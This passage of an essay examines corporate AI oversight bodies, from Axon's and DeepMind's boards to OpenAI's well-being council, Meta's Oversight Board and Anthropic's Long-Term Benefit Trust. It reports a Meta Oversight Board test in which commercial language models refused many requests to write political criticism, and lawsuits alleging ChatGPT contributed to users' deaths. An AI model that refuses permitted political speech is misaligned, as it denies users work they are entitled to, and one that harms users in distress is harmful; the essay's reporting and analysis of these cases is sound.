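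The resignations helped stop the project, but they also removed most of the people who could have objected to the next one. Axon later bought a maker of military drones, as The Markup reported in 2023. It also created a new advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon described the test as early research, not a product launch. Friedman worried that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting.

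Axon may have kept its word in Edmonton, since it had agreed to hold back face recognition while the technology was unreliable, and the technology has improved since 2019. But advice based on a technical flaw weakens as engineers fix the flaw. A board that also objects to accurate face recognition, for example because it lets police track innocent people, should state that reason separately. It could also ask the company to agree in advance what evidence it would need and whom it would consult before changing the policy.

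### DeepMind's ethics board, health panel and bid for autonomy

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sought outside oversight as part of its sale to Google in 2014, and Google agreed to create an ethics board for the technology it was acquiring. Neither company published a list of the board's members or an account of their work, so outsiders could not tell whether the board had influenced anything.

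DeepMind's later panel on health care was far more open. In 2015, the company began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital group in the UK's public health service, the NHS. The project led to Streams, an app that alerts clinicians when a patient's vital signs or blood results are abnormal, and gave DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records. DeepMind set up an independent review panel in 2016 in response to concerns about its handling of the data, according to Research Professional News.

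The nine members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) included its chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, and Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. In *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the company had looked for people "who could be angry and critical". Mustafa Suleyman was a founder of DeepMind, so the panel had a sponsor near the top of the company.

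The panel could not order DeepMind to do anything, but it could find out what the company was doing, and DeepMind had little power to hide the panel's criticism. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society noted, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, that the members signed no non-disclosure agreements and had unfettered access and their own budget. They met every quarter and published a report every year.

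They used that freedom in their first report, in July 2017. Earlier that week, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, had ruled that the Royal Free had not done enough to safeguard patients' data. BBC News' *Google NHS deal rebuked again by DeepMind panel* reported that the panel agreed the original deal was "illegal". ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* gave a milder account, in which the panel criticised the agreement as unclear but found no evidence that anyone had breached contracts or data-sharing agreements.

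Both accounts can be right. A hospital can break data-protection law by sharing records too freely even if the company receiving them keeps to its contract. ITPro also reported that the panel held the NHS responsible for any legal breach, but thought DeepMind should hold itself to a higher standard than other organisations. A sceptic might see the first conclusion, which was convenient for DeepMind, as a sign of capture, though a captured panel would be unlikely to ask for the higher standard.

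DeepMind Health (2017) responded by summarising the panel's recommendations and setting out the changes the company would make. The panel's next report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) included the company's self-assessment against a list of principles and links to its agreements for Streams and its agreement with a hospital trust in Yeovil. Patients and journalists could now look up terms that had caused a national controversy when they were unclear.

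The panel's concerns also went beyond data protection. In June 2018, it said that DeepMind Health should be more open about its business model and explain how it made money, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018). A hospital that comes to depend on a cheap app has reason to ask what the supplier may later want in return.

Less than five months later, DeepMind announced that the team behind Streams would move to Google, while pure medical research stayed at DeepMind. The panel lost its role as a result. A spokesperson told The Verge (2018) that the panel had been "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global effort.

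There is no evidence that Google ended the panel because of its criticism, and the reorganisation is enough to explain the decision. But it was a bad time to lose an independent reviewer, because nobody yet knew whether the hospitals would have to renegotiate their contracts, as The Verge noted. Google could have kept the panel for its work with British hospitals while it designed oversight for the rest of the world.

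The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had also spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy. One of their ideas was to adopt a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review the laboratory's work.

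Google had an understandable reason to refuse. It had bought DeepMind and paid for years of expensive research, and the proposed structure could have left it without control of the results. The founders also had less leverage than in 2014, when they could have refused to sell unless Google accepted specific legal terms. By 2021 they were asking Google to give up control it already had.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

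In late August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that a week later, the company promised new protections for teenagers and people in distress. It promised an expert council in its first post about these improvements, according to *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*.

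OpenAI introduced the members on 14 October. It explained in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it had consulted many of them informally earlier in the year. The council was therefore at most partly a response to the lawsuit, although OpenAI publicly committed to it after the suit.

The eight founding members included researchers on children's use of media, digital treatments for depression, and the effects of technology on emotions. None specialized in suicide prevention, as *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* pointed out. This was surprising, given the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that it also consults a separate network of physicians, which includes psychiatrists and tests how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The council was better suited to questions about healthy everyday use than to designing a response to an emergency.

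The job of OpenAI's council is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI through regular check-ins and meetings. DeepMind's health panel had a budget and the right to publish its advice, but OpenAI has announced neither for its council.

OpenAI says individual members of the council helped decide which parental controls to build first and influenced the wording of the alerts that parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. It also credits the council with contributing to Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) includes praise for the feature from Munmun De Choudhury, a council member.

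These are useful contributions, since a badly worded alert could frighten a parent or make a teenager hide their distress. How much the council added is hard to judge, because OpenAI also consulted more than 260 physicians and the American Psychological Association about Trusted Contact, and the company is the only source on who influenced what.

The dispute over "adult mode" is more informative, because the council opposed something that management wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan for erotic conversations on X hours after OpenAI introduced the council. He had not told OpenAI's staff beforehand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The council unanimously warned against the plan at a briefing in January 2026. Its members feared that users would become emotionally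 dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age check, and one warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach".

By then, OpenAI had already told the members it planned to go ahead. They could still comment on safeguards, but the consultation was weak because the plan was already settled.

The warning about minors was well founded. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, and the age check had a 12% error rate, so about 12 million of them could have had access to erotic chats. Engineers also struggled to stop the model from producing illegal scenarios, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

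OpenAI postponed the launch in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, which is plausible because the company stopped only after the technical and commercial problems had accumulated. By then it also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had told investors that these lawsuits were among the main risks to its business.

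The council may still have affected the outcome. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments before making any decision on the product, and emotional dependence was one of the council's two main worries. If the warning also swayed investors, they may have learned of it through a leak, since newspapers reported it shortly before the company shelved the plan. A council with the right to publish could have issued the same warning itself in January.

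The council still exists, but by June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six of the original eight members. Sara Johansen, one of the two no longer listed, appears to have joined the company. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted a Dr. Sara Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy.

An adviser who takes a job at the company may gain influence, since she can take part in daily decisions. But other members may then wonder whether criticizing the company would hurt their own chances of a job there. A charter could address this by barring members from working for the company until, say, a year after they leave the council. In September 2026, OpenAI announced another group of outside advisers, on mathematics and artificial intelligence.

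### Why the boards failed, and what worked

Of these bodies, only Google's council closed because of whom the company had appointed. With better appointments it could have met, but it still would not have known which projects to examine, and no one would have had to act on its advice. DeepMind appointed forceful critics to its panel without causing a crisis. The panel had a specific subject, and several members knew a great deal about health care, so it was easier to see why each of them was there.

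At Axon and OpenAI, the chief executive announced a plan before the advisers had properly considered it. Advice is harder to accept after a public announcement, because following it would mean reversing the plan in front of customers, investors and staff. Axon broke its promise to consult its board, but this had no automatic consequences, so the members had to choose between staying silent and leaving.

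A charter could offer a middle option. It might require the company to give the board 30 days' notice before announcing any product on an agreed list, and let the board publish its own assessment immediately if the company fails to do so. The board would still have no veto, but the chief executive would know that a surprise announcement would bring a public reply from people who had seen the plans.

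DeepMind's health panel had access, money and the freedom to publish, which together should make an advisory body effective, but it had no right to continue when the business changed hands. Suleyman and colleagues had wanted the panel, but their support was no longer enough to keep it once the Streams team moved to Google. An agreement that bound any successor could have solved this problem. So could hospital contracts that required independent review for as long as the company held patients' data, because Google would then have needed the hospitals' consent to end the review.

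Legal standing would have helped less at Google and Axon. A contract might have stopped Google from closing its council within a week, but the members would still have had to work amid the same protests. Axon's board needed an enforceable right to be heard more than it needed control over the product. But for DeepMind as a whole, the lack of legal standing was the central problem. Its founders wanted protection in case Google's interests diverged from theirs, and only an arrangement that Google could not cancel would have provided it.

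Axon's board and DeepMind's health panel achieved the most. Both worked for more than two years, saw information the public could not, and could speak openly about what they found. They also dealt with a narrow range of products, which let part-time members learn the subject. Google's council, by contrast, was allotted four meetings to cover any difficult question about AI at one of the world's largest companies.

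Four well-known cases can't show that most advisory boards end badly, because reporters write about resignations and closures and seldom about a meeting at which managers quietly dropped a bad idea. The boards' successes are also harder to prove than their failures, because nobody knows what the company would have done without them. Still, the timing of the advice seems to matter. Axon's board kept face recognition out of a product that the company had not yet launched, and OpenAI's advisers improved parental controls while engineers were still building them. The chief executives had already announced their plans for Taser drones and adult mode, and it took resignations, investors or technical failures to make them stop.

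## How can an outsider tell whether a board is performative?

When a company announces a board, outsiders see little more than a list of names and a statement of purpose. Google's council and Axon's ethics board would have been hard to tell apart at that stage, though Google's never met and Axon's kept face recognition off police body cameras for years. The useful evidence comes later, mostly from what the company does when it disagrees with the board.

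### The charge of ethics washing

People who accuse a company of ethics washing usually claim both that its decisions stay the same and that it benefits from seeming to have changed. The technologist Robin Berjon lists the benefits as a better public image, employees who feel better about their pay, and less regulation.

A performative board is supposed to work as follows. A scandal puts a company under pressure, and the company announces a board of respected people. Journalists report the announcement, and legislators have a reason to wait and see how the board does. Meanwhile, the company launches its next product on the date management had already chosen. The board's members don't have to know that it is for show. Sincere critics make it most convincing, and they may take a year or two to realise that nobody acts on their advice.

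Tafani argues in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives* that technology companies use talk of fairness and value alignment to replace law with self-regulation, and that they present political questions as technical ones.

An outsider can at least partly check whether decisions changed. The claim about regulation is much harder to check. Meta's Oversight Board is some evidence against the simplest version of that claim, that having a board prevents regulation. The board took its first cases in 2020, and the European Union still adopted the Digital Services Act, which puts legal duties on large online platforms, in 2022.

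### Decoupling

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this pattern in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then shield their daily work from those structures. This is called decoupling, and it can happen without anyone lying. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a school. The principal can announce a policy to improve teaching, but is not in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Even if they do, the school can play down the test results that would show whether pupils learned any more.

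Later researchers distinguished two kinds of gap. In the first, people ignore the organisation's policy. In the second, they follow it faithfully, but it does little for its stated purpose. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is a good candidate for the second kind, because its results are hard to measure and public scrutiny makes an ignored policy look like a moral failure.

If projects skip the board, outsiders may learn of it from a leaked memo or a resignation. But a board can meet every quarter, read every paper and publish every report while the products stay just as harmful, and outsiders cannot detect this by counting meetings and reports.

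### What ethics staff say about their work

Two studies looked at people whose job is to put ethics into practice at technology companies. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 of them and also drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. The interviewees all worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a sizeable presence in California, and most were team leaders or senior staff with formal responsibility for ethics.

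Nearly all of the ethics staff interviewed named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. Decoupling theory predicts this, but so does the more hopeful theory that such pressure works. The researchers worried that companies were fitting ethics into whatever gaps their existing business left open, but they did not conclude that the jobs were for show. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it. At nearly every meeting the researchers attended, ethics staff discussed how hard it was to include a measure of ethics in annual performance reviews, because companies reward employees for revenue, launches and clicks.

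Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Interviewees generally found product teams friendly and willing to help, but they faced three obstacles. Companies organised work around launches, so objections that would delay a launch often went unaddressed. Staff had targets to meet, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to persuade people. Those who objected anyway took a personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

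Neither sample can show how common these problems are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the most secretive companies are probably underrepresented. Frustrated people may also have been more eager to talk. Neither study examined outside boards, but the findings are relevant to them because an outside board depends on insiders for much of its information. If an engineer is afraid to mention a dangerous test result to their manager, the board is unlikely to hear about it either.

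In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside safety organisations as they had before. They denied being the source of a press leak and acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. The letter can't establish why OpenAI fired them. But whatever the reason, the oversight bodies will learn less if the researchers' former colleagues are afraid.

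### Why critics shouldn't dismiss every board

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing is on the rise, but thinks the backlash has led to a mistake she calls ethics bashing. This means reducing ethics to boards and self-regulation schemes, then dismissing it along with them. Critics who call a board dishonest are making a moral argument, so they can hardly reject moral argument altogether.

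Critics also have a practical reason to distinguish genuine boards from performative ones. If they call every board a sham, a company gets no more credit for a board with money and independence than for one with neither, so it may as well choose the cheaper one.

A weak board can also do more than its founders intended. Once a company gives respected people inside knowledge and a public platform, it has limited control over what they say, as Axon found when most of its board resigned. An essay in Just Security argues for several layers of outside pressure on AI companies, including oversight boards, academic labs and user groups, and counts Meta's board as an existing layer even though the company created it.

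A board's power to embarrass the company is unreliable, though. It works only if the press is interested and the company cares about the coverage. A company can stop caring when its political environment changes, as Meta's did in 2025.

### Seven tests

The theory and the studies suggest what to look for. An outsider can answer most of these questions from public documents and news reports.

| Question | What to look for |
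|---|---|
| Does the company consult the board before it decides? | A request for advice that came before the announcement |
| Can the board set its own agenda? | Cases or reports that management did not ask for |
| Can it publish? | Criticism in the board's own words, at a time it chose |
| Does the company answer? | A written reply to each recommendation, with reasons for refusals |
| Has the board changed or stopped anything? | A decision that management had defended and then reversed |
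| Who pays, and who can remove members? | Money the company cannot take back, and members it cannot dismiss |
| Does the board survive a dispute? | The same powers and budget a year or two after a serious clash |

These tests deserve different weights. Answering recommendations takes little effort, and a company that cares only about appearances can write long, courteous replies. High compliance rates can also mislead. Suppose a board makes 100 recommendations. The company was already planning to do 60 of them, accepts another 15 because they cost almost nothing, and rejects the 25 that would reduce its revenue. It can then report 75% compliance, although the board has barely changed what the company does. A timid board could reach 100% by recommending only what management already wants.

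Disputes are more informative because they show what the company does when following the board would hurt its interests. But a new board may not have had a dispute yet, and a lack of disputes proves little either way. The best evidence about a new board is therefore its charter and funding, which outsiders can examine from the first day if the company publishes them.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, propose a similar list for AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They recommend irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, published decisions with reasons, and a public response from the company to both binding and advisory decisions. The list is good, but it closely matches the design of their own board. It omits any duty to consult the board before a major change, which is the test Meta has failed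 most clearly.

### Who controls Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which had 20 members in July 2026, has the longest public record of any such body. It makes binding rulings on whether individual posts stay up. It also recommends changes to Meta's policies, and Meta must respond to these recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them.

Meta cannot fire members of its Oversight Board, and current and former employees cannot serve on it, nor can employees' spouses. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, which funds a separate company that employs the board's staff. By April 2026, the board had received more than $280 million from Meta, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*.

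This arrangement protects members from removal better than it protects the board's funding. An irrevocable trust stops Meta from taking back what it has paid, but does not oblige it to pay more. In 2024, Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts for the next two, and the staff expected another round of layoffs.

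In May, Meta agreed to add money to the trust. Carozza, the board's co-chair, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money would secure the board's work through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put the sum at $13 million, which is less than half of one year's funding under the 2024 promise.

So every few years, the board has to negotiate with Meta, the company it judges, for the money to keep operating. An endowment of $750 million, a little under three times what Meta has already spent, would avoid this by producing $30 million a year indefinitely at a 4% return. That is a lot of money for an ethics board, but a company of Meta's size could afford it.

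### What the board has changed

The Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions by mid-2026. In its best-known case, it reviewed Meta's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the decision to suspend him, agreeing that he had broken the rules by praising the rioters. But it found that Meta's own rules did not allow an "indefinite" suspension, and told Meta to follow them. Meta replaced it with a two-year suspension.

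In September 2026, the Oversight Board overruled Meta more directly. It ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026). Meta had decided to leave up the deepfake of the councillor, which the board found contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*).

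Legal scholars disagree about what "binding" means here. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that the rulings technically bind no one and that the board exists "at the whim of its creator". No state gave the board its authority. Its rulings have force because Meta promised to obey them and would look bad if it openly broke that promise. That has been enough for rulings on single posts, because obeying them is almost no burden to Meta.

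The board can also prompt Meta to correct a mistake merely by selecting a case. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that the board issues a "summary decision" when Meta changes its mind about a post after the board has selected the case.

But the board receives millions of requests, and some decisions take months. Even if it received only two million requests, 200 decisions would cover just one in 10,000. The board can therefore help most users only through its policy recommendations, which Meta can refuse.

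Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, by Meta's Louise Turner (2026). It is less clear how many Meta has carried out. MediaPost reported that Meta had implemented about 75%. Yoshino and Lemos attribute the same figure to the board, but include recommendations that Meta adopted only in part. Engadget describes it as the share that led Meta to agree to "at least some changes". The figure may therefore count a recommendation that Meta adopted in full the same as one from which it took a single minor point.

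Meta also has some freedom to decide for itself when it has finished with a recommendation. In the appendix to its report, it declared one recommendation about transparency "complete" because it considered its existing reports detailed enough, which may be a fair judgement.

Measured effects are better evidence than compliance rates, but only a few are available. After the board asked for clearer notices to users whose posts Meta removes following government reports, the rate at which users received notices rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, according to Turner. Instagram posts containing an Iranian protest slogan against the country's supreme leader rose by 29% after the board ruled on such content, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a blog's summary of the board's five-year report. The ruling probably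 contributed to that rise, but the protests may have too, by giving people more reason to post the slogan.

The board's criticism of Meta's policy on manipulated media also led the company to adopt new rules for labelling AI content. But in March 2026, the Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* called on Meta to do more to help users identify deceptive AI content during conflicts. Six months later, the board described Meta's deepfake rules as "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", as Bell (2026) reported for Engadget. The board can publish harsh criticism of Meta, but it has had to keep repeating it.

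### The January 2025 changes

In January 2025, Meta made the largest change to its moderation since its Oversight Board began work. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and dropped some hate speech rules that protected immigrants and LGBTQ users. It also stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and would now remove them only if a user reported them, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* explains. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly led the changes after meeting Donald Trump, then president-elect.

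Meta did not consult the board, even though Zuckerberg had once justified creating it by saying that Facebook "should not make so many important decisions" about speech and safety alone. The company had sometimes asked for the board's advice on major policies, but it could choose when to ask.

The board's members put off some pending cases so that they could question Meta again under the new rules. In April 2025, they published a group of decisions and rebuked Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. They also made 17 recommendations, including that Meta check whether the changes could do more damage in countries at war.

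The board let Meta leave up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms but ordered it to remove posts containing racist slurs. In comments to Reuters, Meta welcomed the decisions that left content up or restored it but did not mention the others, according to The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives*.

Meta did not reverse the changes after the rebuke. Later in 2025, though, the board agreed to advise Meta on expanding Community Notes outside the United States. Community Notes lets users add context to one another's posts. Meta had already ended fact-checking in the United States when it sought this advice about other countries. The advice could still protect many people, particularly in countries where a false rumour can start a riot.

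The board survived this dispute but was weaker afterward. Besides the budget cuts, Meta had been referring fewer cases and policy questions to it, according to Platformer's sources. The cuts may have had nothing to do with the criticism. Meta was saving money to build AI infrastructure and moving moderation from people to automated systems, and Nick Clegg, the executive who had supported the board most vocally, left in 2025.

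The Oversight Board regularly overrules Meta on posts and has improved some of its policies, so it is not a sham. But it has the most power over the decisions that matter least to Meta's business. When Zuckerberg changed the company's whole approach to moderation, the board could only criticize the change afterwards.

### The board's work on AI

The board chooses which appeals to hear, and in 2026 it also chose a new focus, AI and young people, announced in *What We’re Working on Next* (Carozza, 2026). In July, it published its first test of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The test was an extension of its cases on government pressure.

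The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek by asking them to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. The requests came from an Australian internet address, so the models were applying something like the restrictions of repressive states to a user in a free country.

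The Oversight Board used only a small number of prompts and could not tell whether the pattern came from the training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. The test is still good evidence of the board's independence, because the board criticised Meta's model as well as its competitors'. In October, the board announced further research on how platforms can use language models for moderation without violating human rights (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). On the same day, it published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

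Studying a company is much easier than getting authority over it. Meta's Oversight Board spent more than a year talking to Meta about reviewing account bans before it took its first such case. The board would also like to work for AI companies, some of which have privately shown interest, according to Engadget. But that would require changes to its governing documents, which Meta had not agreed to by April 2026. Meta's worry is understandable, because it has briefed board members on confidential details of its moderation systems and now competes with the companies they want to advise. Still, needing Meta's permission to take other clients makes the board less independent than its trust suggests.

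Oversight Board members who recommend outside oversight for the AI industry have an interest in seeing it adopted, because their own board needs new sources of money. Their argument might still be right, but the board's method would need a lot of adapting. The board mostly reviews decisions after Meta has made them, which works tolerably well for posts because Meta can restore one it wrongly removed. If a company releases a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, a ruling several months later can't undo the attacks.

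## What power does Anthropic's trust have over the company?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees don't run the company and cannot veto a product, so nearly everything they can do about a dangerous model depends on those four directors. Through them, the trust can affect a release before it happens, which Meta's Oversight Board cannot do.

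### How the trust gained its seats

Anthropic created a class of stock for the trust, called Class T, when it closed a funding round in May 2023. The stock's only function is to elect and remove directors, and it gives the trust no claim on profits. Anthropic wanted five trustees with experience of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in the company. Without that interest, a trustee would not lose money if a delayed release lowered the share price, while an employee with a lot of stock might lose a great deal.

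The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), they serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Management therefore cannot dismiss a trustee for being difficult, though the other trustees could decline to renew a colleague's term.

The trust's power over Anthropic was meant to grow in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which a Yale scholar and lawyers for the company wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The stages depended on the date and on how much money Anthropic had raised, and the company promised the trust a majority within four years. Starting small limited the harm a badly designed trust could do while everyone was learning how it worked. It also left founders and investors in charge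 while Anthropic grew into one of the leading AI developers.

The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors before the company commits itself.

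By February 2026, the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. Holders of common stock elected chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Investors with preferred stock elected the seventh director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the company was preparing to give its founders extra votes for the first time.

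### What changed at the stock market listing

In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) completed its listing by selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $94 billion. The buyers got very little control over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Claim on profits |
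|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The trust kept its four board seats. The listing mainly changed who fills the other three, which the general vote now decides. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill all three. They keep that percentage however many Class A shares the company issues later (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Amazon and Google own about 15% and 13% of the stock, but their Class N shares carry no vote in these elections.

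Extra votes for founders are common at technology companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's arrangement with those at such companies and at the New York Times. Unusually, Anthropic's founders control only a minority of the board. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, wrote that nobody would be able to outvote the seven founders, which is true of general shareholder votes but not of the elections for the trust's four seats.

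The founders must vote their share as a block. If most of them cannot agree, those votes follow the votes of the Class A shareholders. Dario Amodei has some further influence because he votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

The trust's majority is also conditional, because one of its four directors holds a "designated" seat. When the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of the company's employees. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, calls this the board's check on the trust. The trust can therefore choose only three directors on its own, one short of a majority.

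Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can choose most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which reprints a Reuters report. The trust's power therefore allows Amodei, a founder, to sit on the committee that can challenge the trust's choices.

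The prospectus also provides for the loss of either special share. The founders' share will disappear once most of the founders have left. The board will then split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of its seats will come up for election each year. That would slow an investor trying to take over the board. The trust would also face no organised bloc of founders, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company from then on.

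Losing the Class T stock would be more serious for safety. If it passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, but those provisions are a poor substitute for the trust because they do little to make unwilling directors pursue that purpose.

### Could the trustees stop a release?

Suppose the model that helps with cyberattacks is Anthropic's. Management wants to release it before a rival's launch next month, but the trustees think the safeguards are too weak.

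The trustees first have to find out about the problem. Their right to advance notice may not cover a release to paying customers, which is probably not a "transfer" of the model because customers use it over the internet and never receive a copy. But trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks. And at the time of the October filing, the board's safety and risk committee was made up of two directors from the trust's seats, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Either could alert the trustees.

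The trustees cannot order Anthropic to delay the release. According to Popular AI, the prospectus denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They can advise management against the release and, if that fails, ask their four directors to stop it. A majority of the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and a board can meet by phone at short notice. If all four directors favour a delay, they can win the vote 4–3 within days.

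The directors don't have to do what the trustees ask, though, because they must weigh the public purpose for themselves. One of the four might decide that the company should release the model because it also helps hospitals find and repair their own weaknesses. The proposal to delay would then lose 4–3, and the trustees would have to change the board to get the delay.

| Position on the board | What the trustees can do | Plausible time |
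|---|---|---|
| All four trust directors want a delay | Nothing more is necessary | Days |
| One in an ordinary trust seat opposes it | Remove and replace that director | Days with a candidate ready, otherwise months |
| The one in the designated seat opposes it | Propose a replacement, which the committee can send to a staff vote | Weeks or months |
| One trust seat is vacant and the other six directors split 3–3 | Fill the vacancy | Days with a candidate ready, otherwise months |

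If the trustees dismiss one opponent and leave the seat empty, the board splits 3–3 and the proposal to delay the release still fails. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive could also break a tie. The trustees therefore need a replacement who is willing to join the board during a dispute, has no conflict of interest and shares their view of the release.

A staff vote would be hard to predict. Many Anthropic employees own stock and have spent months on the model, and at OpenAI in 2023 the staff were largely responsible for bringing back a chief executive the board had dismissed. Other employees may have joined Anthropic because they worry about exactly this kind of release, and they may understand the test results better than the directors do. Organising the vote would also take time, and none of the trust's powers automatically pauses a release in the meantime. With a rival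 launching next month, management could release the model before the votes are counted.

The trust's directors could still withdraw the model later, but they couldn't undo any attacks. Dismissing Dario Amodei would not remove him from the board as long as the holders of the founders' share kept electing him. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has a more direct power, since it can halt a release itself.

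The trust can therefore act quickly only if its directors already agree with it, so its choice of directors before a crisis matters more than its power to remove them during one.

### Empty seats and a trustee who changed sides

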